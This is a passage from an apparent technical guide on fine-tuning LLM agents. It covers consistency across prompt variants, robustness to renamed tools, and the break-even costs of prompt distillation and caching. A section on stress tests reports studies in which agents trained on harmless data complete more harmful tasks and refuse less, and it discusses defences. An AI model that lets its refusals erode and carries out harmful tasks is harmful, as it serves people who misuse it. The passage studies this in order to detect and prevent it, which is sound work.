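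GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. It was the most reliable of the 46 models, all of which are now old. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest drop, 61.8%. Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 1, which separates rewording from sampling:

| Model | Original prompt, one run (%) | Same prompt, all ten runs (%) | All ten cousins (%) |
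|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Scores fall more across cousin prompts (variants of an original prompt) than across repeated runs of the same prompt, but many cousins are also harder tasks. Llama-3.3-70B scored 88.9% on an original and three rephrasings, about three points below its score on the original alone. When the variants added or changed requirements, it scored about 80%. A system prompt describing the model as highly skilled at following instructions did not help.

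Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and LoRA on about 6,600 other cousin prompts, using correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The model's reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%, while the same amount of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered the score. But the training and test prompts came from the same 541 originals, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The experiment shows that SFT can make a model more consistent across variants of familiar requests, but it doesn't establish that this carries over to new ones.

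DPO on the same prompts did worse than SFT, though this is better evidence about the preference pairs used than about DPO in general. Dong and colleagues suspect the rejected answers were the cause. Many had met some of the requirements, so lowering their probability may also have discouraged the parts that were right. When all the sampled answers were correct, the longest was used as the rejected answer. All the rejected answers came from Llama, so they did not necessarily contain the mistakes Qwen makes. DPO also used the same learning rate as SFT, which may not have suited DPO.

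When a program can check the output, retrying may work better than fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning beat Llama-3.3-70B's single-attempt score when it had three attempts per prompt and a checker to pick a correct one. The refund agent could retry a malformed message this way, but not a refund it has already paid.

### When training makes an agent consistently wrong

Training can make a model repeat a mistake more consistently. SFT does this if the examples show the same wrong action. Reinforcement learning can do it if it rewards whatever the model already does most often. Suppose the refund agent correctly refunds the card in 40% of runs and offers a gift card in the other 60%, and its developers reward it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. As training pushes the share of runs that end in a gift card towards 100%, outcome consistency rises from 0.04 towards 1 and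 average success falls from 40% towards zero.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training on models with known kinds of bad behaviour. The training changed the rate of every kind, so a team can't assume that it won't affect an agent's other faults.

Inconsistency between runs is still a useful warning sign. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agents were 82% to 87% accurate on tasks where they used at most two different action sequences, and 41% to 65% accurate where they used four or more. The link reversed on hard tasks, where most of the consistent answers were wrong.

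With $k$ runs per task, the difference between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks with mixed results. Training can shrink this difference by raising pass^k, so that the agent solves more tasks on every run, or by lowering pass@k, so that it fails every run on tasks it used to solve some of the time. Measuring both shows which has happened. The refund agent in the example is a case of the latter, as its pass@8 falls from 98% to zero.

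A team can also follow individual tasks through training to find losses that averages hide. Ganguly and colleagues sorted problems by how many of the original model's four attempts were correct. Of the problems the 4B model had solved on only some attempts, it solved 86.7% every time after SFT and DPO. However, it became less reliable on 3.5% of the problems it had solved on all four attempts.

Tasks that fail on every run are worth checking by hand, because the test itself may be wrong. The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench could make a correct agent look consistently wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, only about 70% of the consistent answers marked wrong on hard tasks were real mistakes by the agent.

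## Stress tests of trained agents

A stress test of the refund agent might rename `issue_refund`, add a tool or reword the system prompt, then measure how far the score falls. The task stays the same, unlike in the earlier tests on other datasets and unfamiliar types of task, so a fall suggests that the agent learned surface details of its training examples.

That conclusion also requires a test of the same model before its agent training, because a confusing change can hurt any model.

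### Brittleness without agent training

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) altered the tools shown to Qwen3.5-9B in 300 dialogues. They designed the changes themselves, but most have real counterparts. Of the 11 changelog entries they checked from Stripe and Notion, six recorded changes to documentation or parameters, and three recorded the addition or merging of neighbouring tools.

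| Change | Correct calls before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with outdated examples | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Renamed or reordered arguments | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 |

The score with unchanged tools varied by a point between runs, so the first two changes had no clear effect. Adding the extra tool caused nearly all of the drop in score.

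Larger models also do slightly worse when their tools change. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), Zheng, Wu and Chang tested seven general-purpose models, which succeeded on 97.9% of ordinary tasks. Success fell to 91.8% when the researchers changed the tools' names or descriptions, or made similar tools harder to tell apart. Under these changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.8% and GPT-5.4-mini 85.6%. Corrupted or incomplete tool results cut success to 45.5%, although some of those results no longer contained enough information for a full answer.

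Tool descriptions may matter more than the table above suggests. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that replacing a tool's description did more damage than larger edits to the tool, although this result comes from only 25 base tasks. A replaced description can lose information that an outdated example leaves in place.

### New names for familiar actions

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, changed only the names of actions in 16 simulated environments. One version used synonyms, such as `press` for `click`, and the other used meaningless symbols. The prompt still described what each action did. They trained four models with SFT on recorded episodes from AgentGym, a collection of such environments, and tested each model before and after training. The cells below give scores with the original names, synonyms and symbols. WebShop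 is a simulated online shop.

| Environment and model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46.0 / 47.0 / 52.0 | 51.0 / 36.5 / 37.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3-4B | 7.5 / 7.0 / 5.0 | 30.5 / 10.5 / 4.5 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 / 55.3 / 50.8 | 86.2 / 67.1 / 59.5 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma 3-4B | 48.3 / 41.9 / 41.7 | 82.2 / 53.0 / 51.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 / 13.3 / 14.6 | 86.4 / 80.4 / 84.7 |
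| WebShop, Gemma 3-4B | 28.3 / 11.6 / 16.1 | 85.8 / 50.6 / 75.0 |

Gu and colleagues summarise each row as

$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

where $s_0$ is the score with the original names and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores with new ones. For Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, $\Delta$ is +3.5 before training and −14 after. Averaged over all ten AgentGym environments, new names cost the four untrained models 1 to 3 points and the trained versions 4 to 11.

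How much of the training benefit remained after the actions were renamed depended on the environment. On ALFWorld, the trained Qwen model did worse than the untrained one. On ScienceWorld, it kept about 10 points of its 26-point lead, and on WebShop it kept almost all of its gain.

Some trained agents kept using the old names after an explicit correction. One wrote `click`, received the reply "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead", and wrote `click` again. Untrained models rarely made such calls in most environments.

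To measure this habit, Gu and colleagues offered the agent both names for every action. With $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ as the number of times it used each name in a task, and $K$ tasks in all, interface reliance is

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

A value of 1 means no preference. On ScienceWorld, training raised the value from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. The measure misses some failures. AgentLM, an older family of agents based on Llama 2, scored close to 1 on WebShop, but the performance of one AgentLM model on that benchmark fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms. This may be partly because an agent that makes no valid call under either name also scores 1.

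A model without agent training can also fail when names are replaced with symbols. On the same WebShop test, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, but by only two points with synonyms.

Agents tended to be more robust when trained in environments with few actions and many examples of each. Training length also mattered. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes on another set of episodes. On database tasks, its score at first rose with the original names and fell with new ones, though the score with new names later recovered. On ScienceWorld, the gap between the two scores never closed. A team that picks a version by its ordinary test score could therefore choose one that does poorly when names change.

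The AgentGym training also lowered performance in ways unrelated to names. With the original names, Qwen3-14B solved every maze and Wordle puzzle before training but only 32% of each afterwards, and the cause is unclear.

### When one word changes

Even smaller changes can matter. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) reworded the ALFWorld commands and compared success rates (%) for Llama 3 8B Instruct and three agents trained from the Llama 3 8B base model: AgentGym, Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine. Of the three, only AgentRefine had no ALFWorld episodes in its training data.

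| Change | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "clean X with Y" becomes "clean X using Y", likewise for heating and cooling | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item's name and number | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

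Changing "with" to "using" lowered Agent-FLAN's score by 46 points and eliminated its advantage over the ordinary Instruct model. In a separate example, Agent-FLAN made an error after Fu and colleagues reordered the descriptions of the actions. Still, both agents with ALFWorld training outscored Llama 3 8B Instruct in most rows of the results, so they had learned more than the exact wording.

AgentRefine gave up some performance on the original task but averaged 50.4% across the four changes, against 38.2% for Agent-FLAN. Its training data came from GPT-4o, which generated a wide range of environments and played through them, making mistakes and then correcting them. The mistakes stayed in the model's input but were excluded from the loss, so the model learned to correct errors without learning to make them. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 examples, including the mistakes in the loss reduced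 success on the original ALFWorld tasks from 48.5% to 29.9%.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that AgentRefine's robustness comes more from the amount and variety of its data than from the corrections, which they credit. On the four reworded versions, the 8,000-example agent averaged 48.7% without the corrections and 48.5% with them. With half as many examples it averaged 29.7%. The corrections did help in unfamiliar environments. On a set of planning problems, for instance, success was 21.7% with them and 11.7% without.

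### A refund tool with a new name

Suppose the kitchenware shop trained its agent when the refund tool was `refund_order(id)`. Its payment provider then replaces this with `create_refund(order_id, reason)`, where the reason must be `faulty`, `wrong_item` or `changed_mind`. The prompt contains the new schema, but the agent repeats the call from its training examples:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"id": "W1042"}}
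```

The call is to a tool that no longer exists, has the wrong argument name and lacks the reason. The shop's program rejects it, so the customer gets no money, but staff can see the error.

Constrained decoding would ensure that the call is valid, but not that it is correct. An agent that had never needed to give a reason might enter `changed_mind` when the actual reason was a leaking kettle.

Training can discourage memorised calls by giving the tools different names in every example. In one example the schema might be:

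```json
{
  "name": "t7f3",
  "description": "Refund a delivered order.",
  "parameters": {
    "q2": "The order number",
    "m9": "Why the customer wants a refund: faulty, wrong_item or changed_mind"
  }
}
```

The correct output is then:

```json
{"name": "t7f3", "arguments": {"q2": "W1042", "m9": "faulty"}}
```

The next example uses different random strings, so memorizing `t7f3` doesn't lower the loss. The model has to find the tool whose description fits the request and copy its name from the schema.

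Random names alone may not prepare the agent for an extra argument. If every refund in the training data needs only an order number, the agent can still learn that an order number is enough. The shop should also vary which arguments its tools require.

### Masking names in Hammer

In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) developed this kind of training, which they call function masking. They describe three ways names mislead a model. A tool may share its name with one from training but do something else. An argument such as `timeout` may have been a number of seconds in training but now be text such as "10s". The new tools may also follow a different naming style, such as `getOrder` instead of `get_order`.

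Replacing the names in a test set with random strings, while keeping the descriptions, made a small model trained on the xLAM dataset perform much worse. Hammer's performance fell far less.

Two further pairs of models allow a closer comparison because both models in each pair started from the same DeepSeek-Coder model. The xLAM versions were trained with ordinary SFT on the xLAM data, and the Hammer versions were trained on the same data with masked names and randomised default values. Models were scored on choosing the right tool and arguments using F1, which penalises both missing and wrong items. Averaged over five tests, the 7B Hammer model scored 74.9 and the 7B xLAM model 67.7. At 1.3B, the scores were 70.9 for Hammer and 66.8 for xLAM.

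Masking explains only part of Hammer's results. Its training also included 7,500 examples in which the right tool was missing and the correct output was an empty list. These examples taught the model when not to call a tool, but too many of them made its other calls less accurate. For a 1.5B model, the best balance came when they made up about 10% of the training data.

When Lin and colleagues varied the share of masked examples, heavy masking slowed learning on the training dataset but improved results on a different one. The earlier Sokoban experiment showed the same trade-off. These results support the prediction that varied names prevent much of the loss from renaming. Varied names also make accurate descriptions more important, because a model trained this way has little else to rely on.

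### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Stress tests should also cover behaviour that the training was never meant to change. Qi and colleagues, who studied chat models, warned in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the training data are harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues tested whether the same happens to agents.

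The models were trained on ordinary episodes of web browsing or code writing, none of which included a harmful request. Each cell gives the rate (%) before and after training.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web browsing** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
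| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| **Writing code** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. Part of the increase is probably due to greater skill, because GLM and Qwen refused slightly more harmful web tasks than before yet completed many more of them. Llama's results on code are harder to explain by skill, because its success on ordinary tasks did not change while its refusals nearly disappeared. All of these models are now old.

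*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that agents trained on episodes with the harmful steps removed still became misaligned when the model that generated the episodes had been instructed to act harmfully. Without such instructions, the outcome depended on which model generated the episodes.

The largest recent test used chat models and data without tools. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data weakened refusals the most. Fine-tuning with LoRA on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday requests and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions made from seven of the models.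 School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly had little effect.

Studies disagree about whether training on mathematics weakens a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama 3.1 8B, but the same model kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Different training settings could explain this, so a team can't assume that a narrow, harmless dataset is safe.

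The fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the original models' hidden states and applied them unchanged to those of the fine-tuned models. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had in the original models. But at the last token before the reply, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones than before. This suggests that a remedy needs to restore refusal but need not reteach the model what is harmful.

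### Defences

One remedy is to control how the agent's replies begin. Hahm and colleagues noticed that Llama's refusals nearly always began with words such as "I cannot". Forcing every reply to begin with "I can't" made the trained web agent refuse all the harmful tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had a language model propose other openings and kept the one with the best combined score for ordinary success and refusals. On average, this raised refusal rates by 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for code agents, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. Even so, the Llama code agent refused only 36% of harmful tasks.

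Developers often mix general conversations into an agent's training data to keep it from learning too narrowly. When Fu and colleagues added ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, AgentRefine's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction following, rose from 3.96 to 5.91. Its success on unfamiliar agent tasks also improved. But general data can weaken refusals, as the Alpaca results show. A mix meant to preserve refusals should probably include examples of them, though neither experiment tested this.

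LoRA appears to weaken refusals less than full fine-tuning does, but it doesn't prevent the damage. On the same kinds of data, fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered 54% to 84% of harmful requests, while the LoRA versions with weakened refusals answered 34% to 59%. The two methods used different learning rates, so the comparison isn't exact. Across all eight models, 66 of the 120 LoRA versions still crossed the 10-point threshold.

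Shorter training or a lower learning rate may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. With a much lower learning rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its task performance and showed 76.5% less misalignment. Stopping early is less promising for preserving refusals, because in Cao and colleagues' runs a good part of the loss came within the first 25 of 200 steps. It could also leave an agent dependent on old tool names, as the database experiment showed.

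Renamed tools have simpler fixes that need no training. The shop's program could keep accepting `refund_order` and translate it into the new call, if it can get the reason. It could also list the old name beside the new one in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4-mini on 30 tasks with altered tools, and the number of tasks completed successfully rose from 21 to all 30.

Another option is to check each call and let the model repair it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a program that looks for errors such as missing tool names or arguments, shows them to the model and asks it to try once more. This raised accuracy on 200 BFCL tasks with altered tools from 58.0% to 80.5%, while simply asking again barely helped. The method never broke a call that had been right both before and after the tools changed. However, it worked poorly for Llama 4 Scout, which often left out the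 tool's name. It may also fail with trained agents that ignore corrections, like the one that kept writing `click`.

Whatever defences an agent has, it needs to be tested again after each change to the tools, the prompt template or the model, including a change forced by a provider retiring the base model. It also needs the same tests after a new training run, even if the data are identical. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, models whose training runs differed only in their random seed varied by up to 26 points in how often they answered harmful requests.

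For the refund agent, a basic set of tests could run the same cases with:

- the current tools
- renamed tools and arguments
- a new required argument
- an extra tool that resembles `issue_refund`
- the tools in a different order
- a reworded system prompt

The stress test should also include requests that the agent must refuse, such as sending the refund for someone else's order to the caller's own gift card. The shop should also run every case on the untrained model. If both versions fail after a change, the new schema or prompt is the more likely cause, and rewriting it will be cheaper than another round of training.

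## Calculations of tokens and money saved

Teams also fine-tune to cut costs. Training can make an agent cheaper to run in four ways:

- The prompt needs fewer instructions and worked examples.
- The prompt needs shorter tool schemas, or none.
- The agent makes fewer calls, and fewer mistakes that require a retry.
- A small model can do work that otherwise takes a large one.

These savings vary widely. Cameron and Hill-Smith (2026) said in *Trends in AI*, a talk on benchmark results, that the cost of an agent's task depends on the price per token, the number of turns, the number of tokens the model uses, and prompt caching, which reuses the computation for a repeated opening of the prompt. They thought caching might matter most. They found that token prices differ between models by a factor of about 100.

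### Training a prompt into the weights

Prompt distillation trains a model to follow a prompt's instructions without being given the prompt. The refund agent's developers would run the model with its full instructions on several thousand past requests and save the replies. They would then fine-tune the model on the requests and replies, with the instructions removed, so that it learns to check the policy without being told to.

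In this basic version the model trains only on replies that the prompted model wrote, so it gets no practice with its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the learner write its own replies instead. A teacher model, which still has the prompt, then gives its own probabilities for each token of the reply. Averaged over many replies, training lowers

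$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the learner and the teacher assign to each possible token at position $t$. The KL divergence, which measured forgetting in earlier experiments, here measures how much the learner's predictions still differ from the prompted teacher's.

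Ye and colleagues tested both versions with one system prompt for medical questions and another for classifying harmful posts. Each cell shows accuracy (%) on the medical questions, then on the posts.

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Basic distillation | Learner's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 / 70.7 | 72.2 / 75.3 | 75.2 / 77.2 | 76.7 / 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 / 30.7 | 66.4 / 69.5 | 71.0 / 83.3 | 76.3 / 83.1 |
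| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 / 69.1 | 52.6 / 72.7 | 58.5 / 77.0 | 62.3 / 78.1 |

The distilled models beat the prompted ones in all six cases, although they no longer received the prompt. This may be partly because they were trained on questions from the same datasets as the test, while the prompted models had no extra training.

The method also worked on notes of up to 8,192 tokens from earlier attempts at a puzzle. Qwen3-4B solved 9.4% of Sokoban puzzles without notes, 48.4% with the best notes in its prompt and 53.9% after distillation. Its score for following general instructions fell by less than half a point. In another game, basic distillation lowered a 1.7B model's score on that measure by about two points. All of these tasks are much simpler than an agent's work with real tools.

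A team can also train tool schemas into the model's weights. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for a fixed industrial catalogue and then leaves every schema out of the prompt. (QLoRA is LoRA with the original weights stored in compressed form.) This approach suits only tools that rarely change. In the renaming tests, some trained agents kept calling tools by their old names even when the new names were in the prompt, and an agent without schemas has even less information to correct such mistakes.

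*Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trains one artificial input token to replace the whole prompt. Changing a single instruction would still require training a new token.

### The break-even point

Fine-tuning pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{training}} + C_{\text{testing}} + C_{\text{retraining}}}{c_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{after}}}$$

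requests, where the top line adds up the fixed costs and the bottom line is the saving per request. $C_{\text{retraining}}$ covers the further rounds that the team expects to need when its tools, its rules or the base model change. If $c_{\text{after}}$ is no lower than $c_{\text{before}}$, the team never recovers its money.

Suppose the provider charges $1 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Each request has 500 tokens from the user and 200 tokens of output, and prompt distillation shortens the instructions from 6,000 tokens to 500. The output costs $0.0010 per request with or without distillation, so any saving comes from the input.

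Without caching, the input costs $0.0065 with the long prompt and $0.0010 with the short one, so the short prompt saves $0.0055. If the provider caches the long prompt but not the short one, the long prompt's input costs $0.0011 ($0.0006 for the instructions and $0.0005 for the user's text), and the saving shrinks to $0.0001.

| Long prompt | Short prompt | Saving per request | Requests to recover $20,000 |
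|---|---|---|---|
| Not cached | Not cached | $0.0055 | 3.6 million |
| Cached at half price | Not cached | $0.0025 | 8 million |
| Cached at a tenth of the price | Not cached | $0.0001 | 200 million |
| Cached at a tenth of the price | Lengthened to 1,024 tokens and cached | $0.0005 | 40 million |

To recover the $20,000 within a year, the shop would need about 10,000 requests a day in the first case and about 550,000 in the third. A request is one call to the model. The good kettle episode takes four calls, so 200 million requests would cover 50 million refunds.

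The half-price row uses the discount OpenAI offered when it introduced caching in 2024. Calculating the value of a shorter prompt now would give a very different answer than it did then.

On the same 2024 price list, a fine-tuned GPT-4o cost 50% more per token than the ordinary model. In the example, a request with the short prompt on the fine-tuned model would therefore cost $0.0030 including output, compared with $0.0021 for the long cached prompt on the ordinary model. The shop would pay $0.0009 more per request by fine-tuning.

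### What caching requires

A provider can reuse stored computation only for the part of the input, from the beginning, that exactly matches an earlier request. Tool definitions come first in the input, then the system prompt, then the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, changing any tool's name, description or parameters therefore invalidates the whole cache. A timestamp at the top of the system prompt would prevent reuse of everything after it.

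These are the terms in December 2026, with prices as multiples of the ordinary input price:

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from the cache | 0.1, or 0.05 on GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 on Fable 5.2 |
| Writing to the cache | 1.25 for 30 minutes, 2.5 for 12 hours | 1.25 for 5 minutes, 2 for an hour |
| Minimum length | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens on the newest models, up to 4,096 on some older ones |

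Because prompts below the minimum length can't be cached, shortening a prompt can raise its cost. If reading a token from the cache costs $r$ times the normal input price, an uncached prompt of $S$ tokens is cheaper than a cached one of $L$ tokens only when $S < rL$. For the 6,000-token prompt, the limit is 600 tokens when $r = 0.1$ and 300 tokens when $r = 0.05$. At the lower rate, cutting the instructions to 500 tokens would raise the cost of each request. On Claude Fable 5.2, 6,000 cached tokens cost $0.0012 and 500 uncached ones cost $0.0040.

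Lengthening the prompt to the minimum fixes this. OpenAI gives a formula for when that is worth doing:

$$L_{\text{break-even}} = M\left(r + \frac{w - r}{N}\right)$$

$M$ is the minimum length, $w$ is the multiple for writing to the cache, and $N$ is the number of requests that share the prompt. With OpenAI's usual prices and ten requests, a prompt of 221 tokens or more is cheaper if the team expands it to 1,024. The shop could keep about 500 tokens of the instructions it had planned to remove, as in the table's last row. In longer episodes, the growing history can also take a short prompt past the minimum.

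The break-even point depends heavily on how often requests hit the cache. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, an account of a classifier at Airbnb, assumed a hit rate of 71% when they estimated the cost of hosted models, and said this was higher than the rate they had seen in practice. If half of the shop's requests missed the cache, the long prompt's input would cost an average of $0.0038 per request, and the shorter prompt would save $0.0028 of that. The shop would recover the $20,000 after about 7 million requests instead of 200 million. Counting the extra charge for writing to the cache would lower that number further.

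Low traffic also causes cache misses, but it doesn't strengthen the case for training. A shop with one request every half hour might rarely benefit from OpenAI's default cache, but it would need more than 200 years to reach 3.6 million requests. A team should first check why its prompts miss the cache, since a fix such as moving a timestamp takes almost no work.

### Loading tool schemas on demand

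An agent with many tools can save tokens without training if the program adds tool schemas only when the agent needs them. In OpenAI's version, called tool search, developers mark schemas for later loading, the model searches for a suitable tool, and the program adds the result at the end of the input, so the earlier text stays cached. Anthropic is testing a feature that lets developers add or redefine a tool partway through a conversation, also without losing the cache.

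Suppose the shop's agent has 40 tools whose schemas take 150 tokens each, and a typical case needs three of them. At the example's prices, sending all 6,000 tokens costs $0.0060 uncached or $0.0006 cached. Loading only three schemas costs $0.00045 uncached, and a 30-token search request adds $0.00015, for the same total of $0.0006. On-demand loading saves nothing over caching at first, and the model has to process the conversation again in the extra step. In each later step, the three schemas are cached too and cost less than $0.00005, compared with $0.0006 for all 40, so the saving grows with the length of the conversation.

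On-demand loading avoids the cost of training the catalogue into the weights, and the agent always reads the current schema. As with retrieval, its weakness is that the search may miss the right tool.

### Fewer calls, retries and output tokens

With the long prompt cached, a complete request in the example costs $0.0021, so avoiding one request saves 21 times as much as cutting 5,500 tokens from a cached prompt. The 9B model that Ouajdi and colleagues trained made about 1.5 fewer calls per task after SFT. At the example's prices, that would save about $0.003 per task and recover $20,000 after about 6 million tasks. Other methods can also reduce calls. For example, the probe tested on When2Tool does so without changing the model's weights.

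Avoiding retries usually saves less. Fronset's *Models That Get It Right First Time* (2026), a benchmark of models for automated workflows, found that most of the models it listed gave usable output on the first attempt in 96% to 99.9% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 98.5%. If training removed every retry from a model like that, it would save about $0.00003 per request, and the shop would need more than 600 million requests to recover its $20,000. Weaker models waste much more money. MiniMax M3 gave usable output only 74.6% of the time, and in one text-repair task 17.8% of the spending went on output that the program couldn't parse. In such cases, changing the model or using constrained decoding would be easier than training.

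Cutting output tokens saves more money, since each costs as much as 50 cached input tokens in the example. A longer prompt can therefore save money if it shortens the output. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) uses "prompt distillation" to mean turning a stronger model's reasoning into written advice and adding it to the prompt, without any training. Models that used this advice instead of reasoning produced 56.3% fewer output tokens than when they reasoned at full length, but some became much less accurate. Compared with medium-length reasoning, the advice saved 57 to 329 output tokens per task in all six tests and improved accuracy in five. In the example, saving 329 output tokens is worth $0.0016, while 1,000 extra cached tokens of advice cost $0.0001.

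### When the saving comes from a smaller model

Reports of large savings from fine-tuning often compare a small trained model with a large untrained one, which combines two or more changes. The table separates these changes for the shop. It shows the full cost of a request, including output. The small model is assumed to cost a tenth of the example's prices, which is what Anthropic currently charges for Claude Haiku 5.5 on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

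| | Long prompt, cached | Short prompt, not cached |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | $0.00210 | $0.00200 |
| Smaller model | $0.00021 | $0.00020 |

Switching to the smaller model and shortening the prompt together save $0.0019 per request, enough to recover $20,000 after 10.5 million requests. The smaller model accounts for 95% to 99% of the saving, depending on which change comes first. Without caching, its share is 92% if the shop changes the model first and 25% if it shortens the prompt first.

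The Airbnb classifier checks thousands of times a minute whether content breaks the company's rules on transparent pricing. Gibson and Elmalaha fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion effective parameters for this task on hundreds of thousands of examples. Its F1 score rose from 0.563 to 0.902, about equal to the best hosted models, at roughly 1% of their running cost. Every model received the same prompt of about 400 words, so the savings did not come from a shorter prompt.

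Prompt length affected cost far less, since a detailed 2,700-word prompt made the frontier models only 20% to 40% more expensive. Training was still essential because the untrained small model was cheap but inaccurate, and the models fast enough to use were still not accurate enough with the detailed prompt.

A dedicated graphics processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Gibson and Elmalaha found that the hosted models were cheaper below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, or roughly 650,000 to 1.3 million requests a month if traffic is steady. An agent's requests are longer than a classifier's, so the threshold would be different for an agent.

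Agents can break even sooner when each task is expensive. The investor Tunguz quotes a test of 100 agent tasks by the legal software company Harvey. SFT raised the share of tasks that the open model Kimi 2.6 fully completed from 11% to 15%, compared with 14% for Claude Opus. The 100 tasks cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus. At a saving of $8.70 per task, an outlay of $20,000 would be recovered after about 2,300 tasks. But switching to Kimi without training would probably have saved nearly as much, since SFT doesn't change the price of its tokens. Training added four completed tasks, a difference that chance could produce in a test of this size.

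Two companies with products in this area report similar results in finance. In Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B beat a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size on the company's own tool-use tests. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026), Su, Zhu and colleagues trained a model that filtered financial documents better than frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They needed expert labels, which can be the largest part of the fixed cost.

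Sometimes a cheaper model needs no fine-tuning. The monitoring company Arize found that GPT-5.5 passed 69% of easy agent tasks, while gpt-oss-120b passed 65% and cost about 1/24 as much per attempt. On hard tasks, the cheapest models did far worse, and retrying only added to the cost.

### Adapting prompts on a banking benchmark

A cheaper model may fail because its prompt was written for a different one. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (O'Reilly Media, December 4, 2026), Nambiar tested this on a banking benchmark. Models can fail in different ways on the same prompt, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each one. One configuration also passed difficult situations to a larger model. At three budget levels, Nambiar measured success on held-out tasks and the full cost of running the models.

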